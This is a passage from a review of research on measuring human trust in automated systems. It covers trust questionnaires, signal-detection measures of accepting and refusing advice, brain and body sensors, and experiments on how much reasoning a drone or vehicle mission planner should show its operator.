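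Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, tested whether the scale itself could bias responses and found that it skewed them towards positive ratings. They counted at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered. This bias matters most when a researcher interprets a score by itself, for example by concluding that 5.5 out of 7 means strong trust. It matters less when comparing two displays, unless scores on the old display are already so high that the new one has little room to raise them.

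The skew alone does not show whether wording or order causes it. Wording is a plausible cause, since few people would call a route planner deceptive, and their disagreement counts as trust once the researcher reverses the item. Order could matter too, because the unaltered form presents the statements to everyone in the same sequence, and an early statement may influence the answers to later ones. Shuffling the statements for each respondent would even out the effect of order but not remove the effect of wording. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) also warn in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that researchers often borrow trust questionnaires from other fields although nobody has validated them for AI. They chose the scale of Jian and colleagues for a pre-registered test because it is the most common one.

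Kohn and colleagues describe many alternatives, which differ mainly in how finely they divide trust and how long they take to fill in:

| Questionnaire | Items | What the items cover |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | 12 | Trust and distrust, usually as opposite ends of one scale |
| Human-Computer Trust | 25 | Understandability, technical competence, reliability, personal attachment, faith |
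| Körber's Trust in Automation | 19 | Reliability, familiarity, understanding, the developers' intentions, trust itself |
| Trust in Automated Systems Test | 9 | How well people understand the system; how well it performs |
| Lee and Moray's paired questions | 2 | Trust in the machine; confidence in doing the task oneself |
| Desai's dynamic report | 1 | Whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since the last report |

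A questionnaire with several parts can reveal changes that a total would hide. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists Körber's items, which include "The system state was always clear to me" and "The system works reliably". If a new display shows the drone operator the age of the map, she might agree more with the first statement and less with the second. Her overall score could stay the same, and the designer would conclude that the new display had no effect.

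Many researchers write their own trust question, and usually ask only one. Kohn and colleagues found that home-made scales were the most common measure, and cite an earlier review in which such scales made up 31 per cent of measures. Their results are hard to compare, but their brevity may do little harm. In research on mental workload, one question worked as well as a standard set of six, and asking the six repeatedly increased people's workload by 18 per cent. Kohn and colleagues therefore suggest using a single item from a validated scale when time is short, though they note that nobody had yet thoroughly compared short and long trust scales.

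Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) offer a partial comparison in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*. Participants moved a slider to show how far they agreed with the statement "I trust this autonomous system", and filled in the 12-item scale after each trial. The two measures agreed fairly well, with an adjusted R² of 0.72, leaving about 28 per cent of the variation in one unexplained by the other.

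Even a perfect measure of trust can't show on its own whether that trust is calibrated, because it doesn't measure what the machine can do. Suppose one operator gives 5 out of 7 to a planner that is right 95 per cent of the time, and another gives 5 to a planner that is right 60 per cent of the time. If they mean the same thing by 5, at least one of them has misjudged her planner, but the identical scores don't reveal this. No one knows which score a planner with 95 per cent accuracy should get, so experimenters can vary the reliability and check that scores move in the right direction, but they can't tell whether a drop of half a point was too small or too large.

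A longer scale by the army researcher Kristin Schaefer comes closer, because respondents estimate the percentage of the time that a robot will behave in certain ways. A researcher could compare these estimates with the robot's record. The comparison would measure how well people know the robot's reliability, but Kohn and colleagues caution against treating that knowledge as the whole of trust. An average estimate also cannot show whether the operator knows which of today's routes to doubt.

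### What people accept and refuse

An operator's decisions are more informative on that point, provided that the experimenter knows which recommendations were right. Chen and colleagues' table separated proper use from misuse and disuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, turns the same distinctions into two numbers. Let *H* be the share of right recommendations that an operator accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones that she accepts. Then

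sensitivity *d'* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

bias *c* = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*))/2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is about 1.64 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Correct recommendations seem sounder on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap, and she accepts any recommendation that falls above her cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two groups. Bias is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a negative value means she accepts recommendations readily.

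Suppose three operators each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| Operator | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | *H* | *F* | *d'* | *c* | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.5 | −0.40 | 92 |
| B | 64 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.84 | 68 |
| C | 65 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.38 | 84 |

Suppose A and B each receive 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, and each accepts 80. A can mostly tell good advice from bad, while B accepts four in five recommendations regardless of quality. B therefore makes 68 correct decisions, compared with 80 if B had accepted everything. If trust were measured by acceptance rate, A and B would appear equally trusting.

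C can tell the recommendations apart about as well as A but wants to be surer before she accepts one. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, A does better, with 8 mistakes against C's 16. But sending a drone towards a helicopter is much worse than refusing a good route. If a wrong acceptance costs ten times as much as a wrong refusal, A's mistakes cost 44 units and C's only 25. B's cost 176, and an operator who refused every route would lose 80. For a given sensitivity, the cheapest cut-off is

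*c* = ln(*rK*)/*d'*

where *r* is the number of wrong recommendations for each right one and *K* is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong one than to refuse a right one. Here *r* is 0.25 and *d'* is 2.5, so the best *c* is about −0.55 when the costs are equal and about 0.37 when a wrong acceptance is ten times worse. C, who accepts only 66 recommendations, has almost exactly the right cut-off for dangerous work. A designer who saw acceptance fall from 80 to 66 after a change to the display might think that it had damaged trust.

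The method is weakest in estimating *F*, because good machines make few mistakes. A's 4 acceptances out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8 to 42 per cent, and that uncertainty alone puts *d'* between 1.9 and 3.0. A planner that is right nineteen times in twenty would give only five wrong recommendations in a hundred. If the operator accepts none of them, *F* is 0 and *d'* becomes infinite, so researchers usually add a small correction to the counts. Experimenters can get more data by making the machine fail more often, but then they are studying a less reliable machine.

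Acceptance is also weak evidence of trust when the person would have done the same thing anyway, as when an operator had already decided on the valley before the machine recommended it. According to Kohn and colleagues, some researchers therefore ask for the person's own choice first and count only the cases in which the machine disagrees. They also distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert or recommendation, from reliance in a narrower sense, which is leaving the machine alone when it gives no alert. Because this kind of reliance involves no recommendation to accept, researchers look at how many failures people catch when the machine does not flag them.

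Trust is only one influence on these figures. Busy people may rely on the machine because they have no attention to spare, and Kohn and colleagues warn that researchers can mistake this for high trust. An operator with three other drones to watch has less time to look at the map, which lowers her *d'*, and she may also accept more readily, which lowers her *c*. But people rely more on themselves when they see a large risk, so the same operator might behave like A over an empty field and like C near a helicopter, without changing her opinion of the planner.

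Lee and Moray ask about self-confidence as well as trust because, on their account, people hand over a task when they trust the machine more than they trust themselves to do it. An experienced operator may rate the planner 7 out of 10 and her own route-finding 8, and so override it. A beginner who rates the planner 5 and herself 3 will accept its routes. Someone who saw only the logs would conclude that the beginner trusts the planner more, although she rated it lower.

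Other behavioural measures have similar problems. Researchers have treated quick decisions as a sign of trust, but people also decide quickly when they are in a hurry. Checking the machine's work is perhaps a better sign of distrust, especially if checking carries a penalty. In some experiments, participants lost 30 seconds each time they checked. But people with too little to do may check simply because they can. Kohn and colleagues recommend pairing any behavioural measure with a questionnaire, which helps researchers judge whether trust or something else affected the behaviour.

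The two do not always change together. In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022), 38 students worked in 19 teams, each made up of two students and a software agent whose moves the researchers had scripted. The teams studied past crime records for Denver and placed pins on a map to show where police resources should go. In each of eight six-minute rounds, the agent placed 12 pins, which the students could move but not delete. In some rounds the agent gave its reasons and its level of certainty, and in others it gave neither. The researchers also varied the agent's reliability. After each round, the students answered four questions about their trust in the agent.

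Reported trust fell by about 0.3 points when the agent gave no reasons, and by about as much when it was less reliable. Reliance, which the researchers measured as how many of the agent's pins a student left in place, did not change significantly in either case. The estimated drop was about a third of a pin out of 12, and the margins of error make a drop of more than about three quarters of a pin unlikely. In Chien and colleagues' drone experiment, by contrast, explanations did change people's behaviour.

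Eloy and colleagues suggest that working in pairs may have made their measure less sensitive, because two people with a shared reward have to agree before they move a pin. The measure also cannot distinguish a student who approved of a pin's placement from one who never got round to moving it. Nor does it separate good placements from bad ones, so it cannot show whether the students should have moved more pins. The experiment is still a warning to designers, because a team that had used only the questionnaire would have concluded that explanations changed how people worked with the agent.

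### Signals from the body and brain

Questionnaires interrupt people, and behaviour has many causes, so some researchers hope to estimate trust from sensors while a person works. Eloy and colleagues measured students' brain activity with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), in which a cap shines near-infrared light through the scalp and detects the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. When the agent gave no reasons, the students showed more activity in an area at the side of the forehead that other studies link to mental effort, and less in an area nearer the middle that has a role in judging other people's intentions.

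Eloy and colleagues also compared the 15 seconds before a student moved one of the agent's pins with similar periods in which the student left the pin alone. The brain area involved in judging others was more active before students moved a pin, but only in rounds where the agent gave reasons or was more reliable. The researchers conclude that it is feasible to predict from brain data whether someone will trust the agent. This goes further than their analysis, which compared group averages. They did not train a model to predict individual decisions, so the study gives no accuracy figure. Four brain regions, two blood signals and four conditions allow 32 such comparisons, and chance alone would make one or two of them look significant. The extra activity may also have come from planning where to put the pin. The researchers treated moving a pin as distrust, although in the same experiment reported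 trust had changed while the number of moved pins hardly had.

Two studies from 2025 did build predictive models. *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* (Bales, Hayman and colleagues, 2025) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Ten students, each wearing 62 electrodes, supervised a simulated robot arm as it put coloured cubes on a rack in a space station. The arm's accuracy switched unpredictably between 90 and 30 per cent. The students could move a slider at any time to rate their trust, and each did so between 66 and 281 times in about an hour.

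For each student, the researchers built one kind of model from the strength of the signals in different brain regions and another from how closely those signals were synchronised. They then tested how well the models predicted slider positions that had not been used to build them. The models based on connections between regions usually did better. The reduction in error ranged from 1–5 per cent for one student to 55–67 per cent for another.

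The largest improvement reflects the weaker model's poor performance more than the better model's accuracy. The figures for that student imply that the signal-strength model had a typical error of nearly 0.8 on a slider that runs from 0 to 1, while someone who guessed the middle every time could never be wrong by more than 0.5. The test was also easy, because the researchers picked the held-back reports at random from the same hour. The model could be asked to predict a report made seconds before or after one it had already used, when the student's trust and brain activity would have been much the same. Each model also used 30 features, which is a lot for the student who made only 66 reports. The models were least accurate for the students who moved the slider often and by large amounts, though designers probably most want to follow operators whose trust swings sharply.

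Rindfuss and colleagues collected much more data from each person. Twelve participants came to the laboratory on four days and supervised software that searched satellite data for troop movements. The software was right either 67 or 84 per cent of the time and explained itself in terse or natural language. The participants wore sensors for heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, EEG and fNIRS. Every 45 seconds the task paused so that they could rate their trust on the slider, which produced 2,304 reports. The researchers also logged what they call embedded measures, such as how often people opened the software's evidence and how often they agreed with it.

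A selection procedure kept about 320 of 680 candidate features on average, and a linear model used them to predict the slider value. On trials left out of training, the model reached a Q² of 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The typical error was 0.13 on a slider from 0 to 1.

The figure is good, but it combines how well the model tracks changes in a person's trust with how well it tells people apart. Some participants gave low ratings throughout and others high ones, so a model could score well just by identifying the participant. The held-back trials came from the same people on the same days as the training trials, and the predictors included personality scores, age and race, which stay the same for each person. A comparison with guessing each person's average for the day would show how much the model adds. Errors per person ranged from 0.07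 to 0.21, and the model did worst with two participants whose trust changed sharply from one report to the next. Its predictions were less accurate when the researchers held back all of a person's data instead of some trials.

Models like these would therefore have trouble with a new operator. Bales and colleagues built a separate model for each student and did not test any model on a different student. A robot that used their method would first need many trust reports from each member of the crew, but Webb and Hunt want robots that can join people who have never met them. Eloy and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from an earlier fNIRS study by Hirshfield and co-workers, whose model detected suspicion with 76 per cent accuracy in people who were not in its training data. But the participants were suspicious of a human partner, and they did a single laboratory task.

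None of these studies tested a model on a second task either. Bales and colleagues argue that brain signals should carry over to new tasks better than behaviour, since clicks and glances depend on the particular screen. That is plausible, but brain signals also depend on the task. An area linked to mental effort will be active during any hard job, whether or not the person trusts the machine. Rindfuss and colleagues' selection procedure kept 11 of the 16 embedded measures and only 35 of the 125 EEG features. This suggests that part of the model's accuracy came from actions specific to that screen, though it doesn't prove that behaviour predicts trust better than brain signals do. One of the 16 embedded measures was obtrusive, because participants had to report after each trial how much they had relied on the software.

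Simpler signals, such as heart rate and skin conductance, are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Researchers have tried them because a person who trusts a machine should feel less stress while working with it, but an operator working during a flood has many other reasons to be stressed. Kohn and colleagues doubt that these signals will ever be more than moderately related to trust and advise against using them as the main measure. They think better of eye tracking because people tend to look less at a machine they trust, and researchers have since recorded gaze in a study of programmers working with AI. However, an operator may also look away from one drone because another needs attention.

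Sensors can also give wrong readings. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Team Trust Metrics*, Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020) studied 28 military cadets who operated a simulated armed robotic vehicle in pairs. The cadets' wristbands calculated heart rate incorrectly, so the researchers recalculated it from the raw pulse signal. They also collected questionnaires, gunnery scores, facial expressions and recordings of the crew's speech. They concluded that self-reports and performance ratings miss part of the trust within a team, and recommended combining several kinds of measure.

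### Problems that all the measures share

Combining measures is harder because researchers have no reliable measure of trust to check them against. Rindfuss and colleagues trained their model on the slider and checked the slider against the scale of Jian and colleagues, which they call a gold standard, although Gutzwiller and colleagues had found that scale to be biased. A model trained on slider reports can at best reproduce them, including any errors that arise when people misjudge their own trust or give the answer they think the experimenter wants.

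Behavioural measures have one advantage in the laboratory, where the experimenter knows which recommendations were wrong. *d'* can therefore measure how well people tell good advice from bad, which is often the more useful thing for a designer to know. Outside the laboratory, no one may know which recommendations were wrong. For example, if the operator refuses the valley route, no one may ever find out whether the drone would have met the helicopter.

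Trust also changes while researchers measure it. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, repeatedly asked people about their trust during automated drives in a simulator, where some drivers experienced a malfunction. One questionnaire at the end of the drive would not show whether trust had been steady or had collapsed and recovered. Kohn and colleagues favour frequent short reports, which researchers can use to calculate the area under a curve of trust over time. But the area reflects only average trust, so an operator whose trust stays at 65 out of 100 has the same area as one whose trust is 80 for half the mission and 50 for the rest.

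Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, model the changes themselves. They used data from 51 people who supervised a simulated group of robots searching for survivors. Many earlier models treat good and bad performance symmetrically, but trust may be quick to lose and slow to gain. Williams and colleagues therefore use one equation when the robots perform below some threshold and another when they perform above it. Without the term for the environment, and away from the ends of the scale, the simplest version is

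next trust = *α* × present trust + *γ* × performance (below the threshold)

next trust = *β* × present trust + *δ* × performance (above the threshold)

The researchers estimate the four constants from people's reports, either for each person, for groups of similar people or for everyone together. An invented example shows why the asymmetry between failures and successes matters. Suppose each failure lowers trust in a planner by 30 points and each success raises it by 5. If the planner fails once in ten times, it regains the lost trust before the next failure. If it fails once in five times, four successes restore only 20 of the 30 points, so trust keeps falling even though the planner is right 80 per cent of the time. Two operators who filled in a questionnaire at different points in this decline would give the same machine quite different scores. Researchers use other measures for how quickly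 a team's performance recovers after a failure.

Tracking changes in trust takes many reports, and every report disturbs the task. In Eloy and colleagues' study, students spent an average of 106 seconds answering questions after each round, and pilot studies had shown that people could comfortably do the task in the sensor cap for two hours at most. Rindfuss and colleagues stopped the task every 45 seconds. Bales and colleagues avoided fixed interruptions by letting students report on a slider whenever they liked, but some seem to have moved it back and forth while still making up their minds. Williams and colleagues suggest asking only when something has changed noticeably and using a model of similar people to estimate the missing reports.

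Even a brief question about trust can change the operator's trust. An operator asked how far she trusts the valley route may check the map again before answering and notice that it is two hours old. She would then refuse the route, and the experiment would show good calibration that she might not have had without the question.

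## Experiments on what a mission planner should show its operator

Several laboratories study transparency with a task close to the drone operator's choice in the valley. Software recommends a plan for uncrewed vehicles, and the participant accepts it or picks an alternative. The experimenters, who know which plan is better, vary how much of the software's reasoning appears on the screen and measure whether people accept more of its good plans and refuse more of its bad ones. Accepting more good routes saves time, but only refusing bad ones keeps a drone away from a helicopter. Most of these experiments found that showing more reasoning led people to accept more good plans, but few found that it led them to refuse more bad ones.

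### Defending a base

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an influential early experiment in which participants defended a simulated military base with a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the software offered a top recommendation and a second plan. Every participant used three versions of the display, which added the three SAT levels one at a time. Participants performed better as the display showed more, and their workload and response times did not rise.

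The experiment suggested that transparency helps operators without drawbacks, and later work partly supports this. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) also used a base-defence task. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, reports that in studies of this type, people made more correct decisions when transparency was greater. In one of these studies, they accepted more good proposals and refused more bad ones. The review also lists one study with multiple vehicles in which greater transparency came with slower responses.

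*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies of SAT-based displays in which trust rose with transparency up to a point, but adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further. This is acceptable if the aim is calibrated trust, since showing a planner's uncertainty shouldn't necessarily make operators trust it more.

### Choosing the better vehicle

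A group at the University of Western Australia has run the longest series of these experiments, mostly with students. In each short mission, the participant chooses which of two vehicles to send to a search area. The screen shows each vehicle's travel time, its fuel use and how easily others could discover it, along with the weight each factor carries in that mission. Symbols on the map show rain and other conditions. A symbol on a vehicle's path changes one of that vehicle's figures, and the participant can ignore symbols that are on neither path. Software called the Recommender weighs the factors and presents the vehicle it rates higher as Plan A.

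The plain display shows the recommendation and how the software ranked the three factors. The detailed display adds bar charts of each vehicle's scores, with the conditions the software took into account and the amounts it added or subtracted. If the software has overlooked a storm, the storm's symbol is missing from the bar, and an attentive participant can spot this by comparing the chart with the map.

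Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave this task to 131 students. Each did 100 missions with the plain display and 100 with the detailed one, and the Recommender was right 75 per cent of the time. The students accepted 86 per cent of good recommendations with the plain display and 91 per cent with the detailed one. They rejected 72 per cent of bad recommendations with the plain display and 73 per cent with the detailed one, a difference well within chance. With the detailed display, they also decided about a second faster, reported slightly less workload and trusted the software a little more.

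At those rates, the detailed display led people to accept almost four more good plans per 100 recommendations and to refuse 0.25 more bad ones. Total mistakes fell from 17.5 to 13.5, or by 23 per cent. But if accepting a bad plan does ten times as much harm as refusing a good one, the total harm falls by only about 8 per cent. The display is therefore a clear improvement for delivering parcels but only a slight one for flying near a helicopter, where accepting a bad plan can do much more harm.

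The students got better at telling good advice from bad, and their sensitivity, *d'*, rose from 1.81 to 2.15. But they also became readier to accept whatever the software recommended. Their bias, *c*, moved from −0.25 to −0.39, which offset nearly all the improvement in refusing bad advice. Based on the signal detection formulas, they would probably have refused about five percentage points more of the bad plans if their bias had stayed the same.

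Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers about this shift towards agreement, but it was sensible for the students' own accuracy. When three recommendations in four are right and accepting a bad plan is as bad as rejecting a good one, the best value of *c* at their new sensitivity is about −0.5, so they could have accepted even more readily. If accepting a bad plan is ten times worse, the best value is about +0.6, and they were moving the wrong way. The experiment can't show whether people facing real danger would move in the same direction.

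With the plain display, the Recommender seems to have left the students about as accurate as they were on their own. In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, they chose correctly 82 to 84 per cent of the time. With its help, they were right in about 82.5 per cent of missions using the plain display and about 86.5 per cent using the detailed one. However, the practice and test missions are not strictly comparable, and the researchers did not set out to compare them.

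### When the planner is more or less reliable

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested a planner called the Recommender with 193 people in four groups. The planner was reliable in either 65 or 90 per cent of missions, depending on the group. All four groups could see its final scores, but only two could see how it had reached them.

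Participants had to pick a plan and also say whether the software's information was accurate. A good plan counted as correctly accepted only if the participant got both answers right. Correct acceptance rose from 88 to 94 per cent when the calculations were visible. Most of the gain came from people using the less reliable software. Without the calculations, they did about one standard deviation worse than people using the more reliable software (*d* = 1.06), but the two groups did not differ significantly when the calculations were shown.

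Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency removed the disuse that unreliable software causes. The measure makes this slightly less certain, because it counted people as having failed if they chose the right plan but missed a harmless error in the figures, even though they had not refused good advice. But the effect remained when the researchers compared only missions that were identical in both conditions, so it did not arise just because one group had more errors to find.

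Among people who could see the calculations, those with the less reliable software refused 76 per cent of its bad plans, and those with the more reliable software refused 65 per cent. People with the more reliable software who could not see the calculations refused 67 per cent. The bar charts therefore did not visibly help people catch the rare mistakes of a good planner, which is the situation Endsley's automation conundrum describes. The researchers suspect that people stopped checking the charts, but they did not track eye movements and could not rule out that people looked and failed to understand. The estimates are also rough, because in the 90 per cent condition the software gave inaccurate information in only 12 of 120 missions, and not all of those led to a bad plan.

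### Telling the operator how sure the software is

People may stop checking a planner that is usually right, so it might help if the planner showed them when to check. Tatasciore and colleagues also tested this idea. About half of their students saw a label that described the Recommender as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned beforehand that these meant 90 and 60 per cent. The labels were accurate, but students who saw them did no better overall than students who did not, with either display.

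The labels changed how readily people agreed with a plan, but did not make them better at telling good plans from bad ones. They refused 74 per cent of bad plans with the lower label and 64 per cent of those with the higher one. They accepted 87 per cent of good plans with the lower label and 91 per cent with the higher one.

Part of the explanation is that advice with the lower label was still right 60 per cent of the time. Such advice is worth following if you know nothing else, so the label alone was never a reason to refuse a plan, only to check it more carefully. The researchers contrast their result with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft and the low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time. Pilots who saw the confidence display were less prone to automation bias, and some of them rejected all low-confidence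 advice, which was a good rule in that experiment.

If both kinds of mistake count equally, the formula for the best cut-off gives a *c* of about −0.22 for the lower label, and the students averaged −0.23. For the higher label it gives about −1.2, but the students averaged −0.53, so they were more careful with confident advice than was best for their score. Following the formula would have meant accepting well over half of the software's confident mistakes, which is a poor policy for anyone whose planner might be confident because its map is old.

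### Letting people ask for more detail

People might study the detailed display more closely if they had chosen to see it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this idea in two experiments with 73 and 88 students, using a Recommender that was right 80 per cent of the time. The students asked for the detailed display in 39 per cent of missions in one experiment and 43 per cent in the other, although there was no penalty for asking. Between a sixth and a quarter of the students never asked for it.

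In the smaller experiment, participants asked for the explanation more often when a mission looked hard, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. A drone operator who did the same would open the explanation for a complicated route over empty fields but not for a simple route near a helicopter. Participants were no more accurate when they could choose whether to see the explanation than when it was always or never shown.

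The detailed display did not reliably improve sensitivity in either experiment, even when it was always on. People again accepted more good plans (*d* = 0.43 and 0.46) without refusing more bad ones. In the smaller experiment, the researchers had mixed the two displays and given students time to study each mission first. When they dropped both features, results moved closer to those of their earlier work. The benefit also depended on practice. In the larger experiment, sensitivity did not differ between the displays in the first 50 missions, but it was clearly higher with the detailed display by the last 50 (*d* = 0.60).

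Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues then pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones. Across the six, the detailed display improved acceptance of good plans, sensitivity, speed, workload, trust and usability, but not refusal of bad plans. The pattern is stable, but it comes from one research group using one task and similar bar charts. Other experiments that the group cites found that the detailed display did not offset the harm from time pressure or a second task. A 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and co-workers found that more transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

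### Where explanations changed little

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, used a task in which evidence builds up over time. Participants steered a ship on a screen with six others. One of the six was either closing in on their ship or shadowing it, and they had to work out which ship it was and what it was doing. Software highlighted the most likely suspect and was right 87 per cent of the time. Half of the 126 people in the analysis also saw a sentence explaining the choice, for example that a ship had shadowed theirs in 13 of the last 15 moves.

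Highlighting a ship raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, to 75 per cent. Adding a sentence of explanation did not measurably improve accuracy, although people who saw it trusted the software more (5.49 against 5.03 on a seven-point scale). When the software highlighted the wrong ship, 74 per cent of those with the explanation agreed with it, compared with 68 per cent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People paused for about half a second longer when the first explanation appeared, so they probably read it.

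The sentence may have told participants what they could already see. When they picked the right ship, they named its behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time, with or without the sentence. Keeping track of six moving ships may also have left them little attention for reading it.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had students steer a ship to avoid collisions, with help from software that recommended a turn. In one experiment with 56 students, half saw a confidence figure beside each recommendation. The figure made no significant difference to whether they followed good or bad advice. But it ranged only from 65 to 80 per cent, while the software was right about 59 per cent of the time on the hardest problems and always right on the easiest. Because the figure understated how much the software's accuracy varied, the experiment is a weak test of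 a well-calibrated confidence display.

Their other experiment is more encouraging. Navigation rules generally favour turning right to pass behind the other ship, and people had been reluctant to follow the software when it recommended turning left. The researchers built the rules into its calculations and explained this to 72 students before they started. The students followed correct advice to turn left 61 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study. They followed wrong advice 68 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent. The explanation was short and took up no room on the screen. But the two studies tested different people at different times, and the software had also changed, so the improvements can't be attributed to the explanation alone.

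### Reasons that help and details that confuse

The clearest improvement in refusing bad advice comes from a convoy experiment. In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), 60 people supervised three military vehicles moving through a simulated town. Software called RoboLeader proposed 18 route changes over three missions, six of them wrong. Participants also watched the vehicles' cameras for threats and read messages from their commander, some of which contradicted or updated the information on the map.

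One group saw only the proposal and accepted an average of 3.25 of the six bad routes, slightly more than the three expected by chance. Another group also saw the reason for each proposal and accepted an average of 1.14. A third group saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one, four or six hours, and accepted an average of 2.65, so adding the age undid most of the benefit of giving the reason.

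This matters for the drone operator in the valley, whose problem is the age of the map. Wright deliberately chose the age of information as a detail that a designer might well include but a user might not know how to apply. A four-hour-old report could be worthless or still good, depending on how quickly things change. Wright interprets the result as showing that ambiguous information encourages complacency, though the experiment measured what people accepted, not why they accepted it. The result is evidence against showing the age alone and leaving the operator to interpret it. A display might instead warn that airspace closures often change within an hour and that the planner has not checked them for two hours, though none of these experiments tested such a warning.

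Reasons helped people refuse bad advice here, though they had hardly done so in Western Australia. A likely explanation is that the convoy supervisors had another source of information. If RoboLeader gave a reason that the commander's message had just contradicted, they could see the conflict without calculating anything. In the vehicle task, finding a mistake meant checking several figures against the map. The drone operator who has heard about the helicopter on the radio is in the same position as the convoy supervisors, provided the screen shows her that the planner is treating the valley as clear.

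These results are tentative because each group had only 20 people and overall scores on the 18 proposals did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. They rejected more proposals whatever the display showed, and the reasons then made little difference, while the added age again seemed to encourage complacency. In the first experiment, the group that was best at refusing bad routes nevertheless gave the software the lowest trust scores.

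The table compares the experiments for which both kinds of result are available. Each arrow points from the plainer display to the one with more information.

| Experiment | Information added | Good advice accepted | Bad advice refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 131 people | Calculations, in bar charts | 86 → 91% | 72 → 73% |
| Gegoff and colleagues, 193 people | Calculations, in bar charts | 88 → 94% (strict measure) | No reliable change |
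| Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 73 people | Calculations, in bar charts | 88 → 92% | No reliable change |
| Wright, two groups of 20 | Reasons, in text | 93 → 91% | 46 → 81% |
| Wright, two groups of 20 | Age of the report, added to the reasons | 91 → 94% | 81 → 56% |
| Patton and colleagues, 126 people | Reasons, in text | 86 → 88% (all advice) | 32 → 26% |
| Pharmer and colleagues, 56 people | Confidence figure | 75 → 76% | 51% or less: 49 → 39% |

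The changes in the last two rows are within chance, as are those in the acceptance of good advice in the convoy experiment.

### Text or graphics

Gegoff and colleagues found that people decided faster with more information, in 13.5 seconds instead of 18, and reported less workload. Many earlier studies had found no such benefits. Gegoff's team suggests that its icons and bar charts were quicker to take in than the text that other researchers had mostly used.

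The review by van de Merwe and colleagues offers a little support. In one of the studies it covers, more transparency raised workload, mainly on the physical demand scale, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. But another study combined text boxes and bullet points with graphics, colours and faded icons, and found no change in workload. The convoy experiment also used text, and showing reasons did not slow people down.

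None of these experiments showed the same information to one group in words and to another in pictures. They differ in task, content and how much participants had to remember, so the advantage of graphics remains a plausible guess. Any advantage probably depends on the content. For example, a bar chart suits a comparison of fuel use, while "helicopter reported in valley" is quicker to read as a sentence.

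### Why the reviews disagree

Pharmer and colleagues summarise a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, which found that transparency improved accuracy by a large amount and speed by a medium amount, but also made people depend more on the automation. Wickens also co-authored both of the ship experiments in which explanations had little effect.

Van de Merwe and colleagues are more reserved. They see a promising trend for transparency to improve situation awareness and performance when people respond to proposals or supervise a system, usually without extra workload. But the results vary a good deal. Of the nine studies that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement and others found none. They also describe an earlier review of five experiments, which found the evidence for the main transparency models incomplete or inconclusive, partly because researchers had designed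 quite different displays for the same SAT level.

The studies may disagree partly because of how they define accuracy. When most advice is right, people score higher if they accept more of it. Suppose a planner is right 75 per cent of the time and a new display leads people to accept five percentage points more of its advice, good and bad alike. They will make 2.5 percentage points more correct decisions without becoming any better at judging the advice. An average of such scores can therefore show a real gain without measuring whether operators catch mistakes. The meta-analysis also found that dependence on the automation increased, which researchers would count as a success in one study and a warning in another.

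The reviews also differ in what they include. The meta-analysis treated raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about the algorithm as forms of transparency, but the experiments above suggest that these have different effects. Van de Merwe and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed articles and conference papers, and kept 17 of 1,714 search results. Researchers and journals tend to favour experiments that find an effect, so averages of published results may be too high. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues raise this problem, and they included their own disappointing experiments in their pooled analysis.

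Another problem is that all 17 studies in the review compared less information with more. If the fullest display works best, its designer can't tell whether people needed everything on it or just one line. This matters because one extra detail reversed most of the gain in the convoy experiment.

### How far the results carry over

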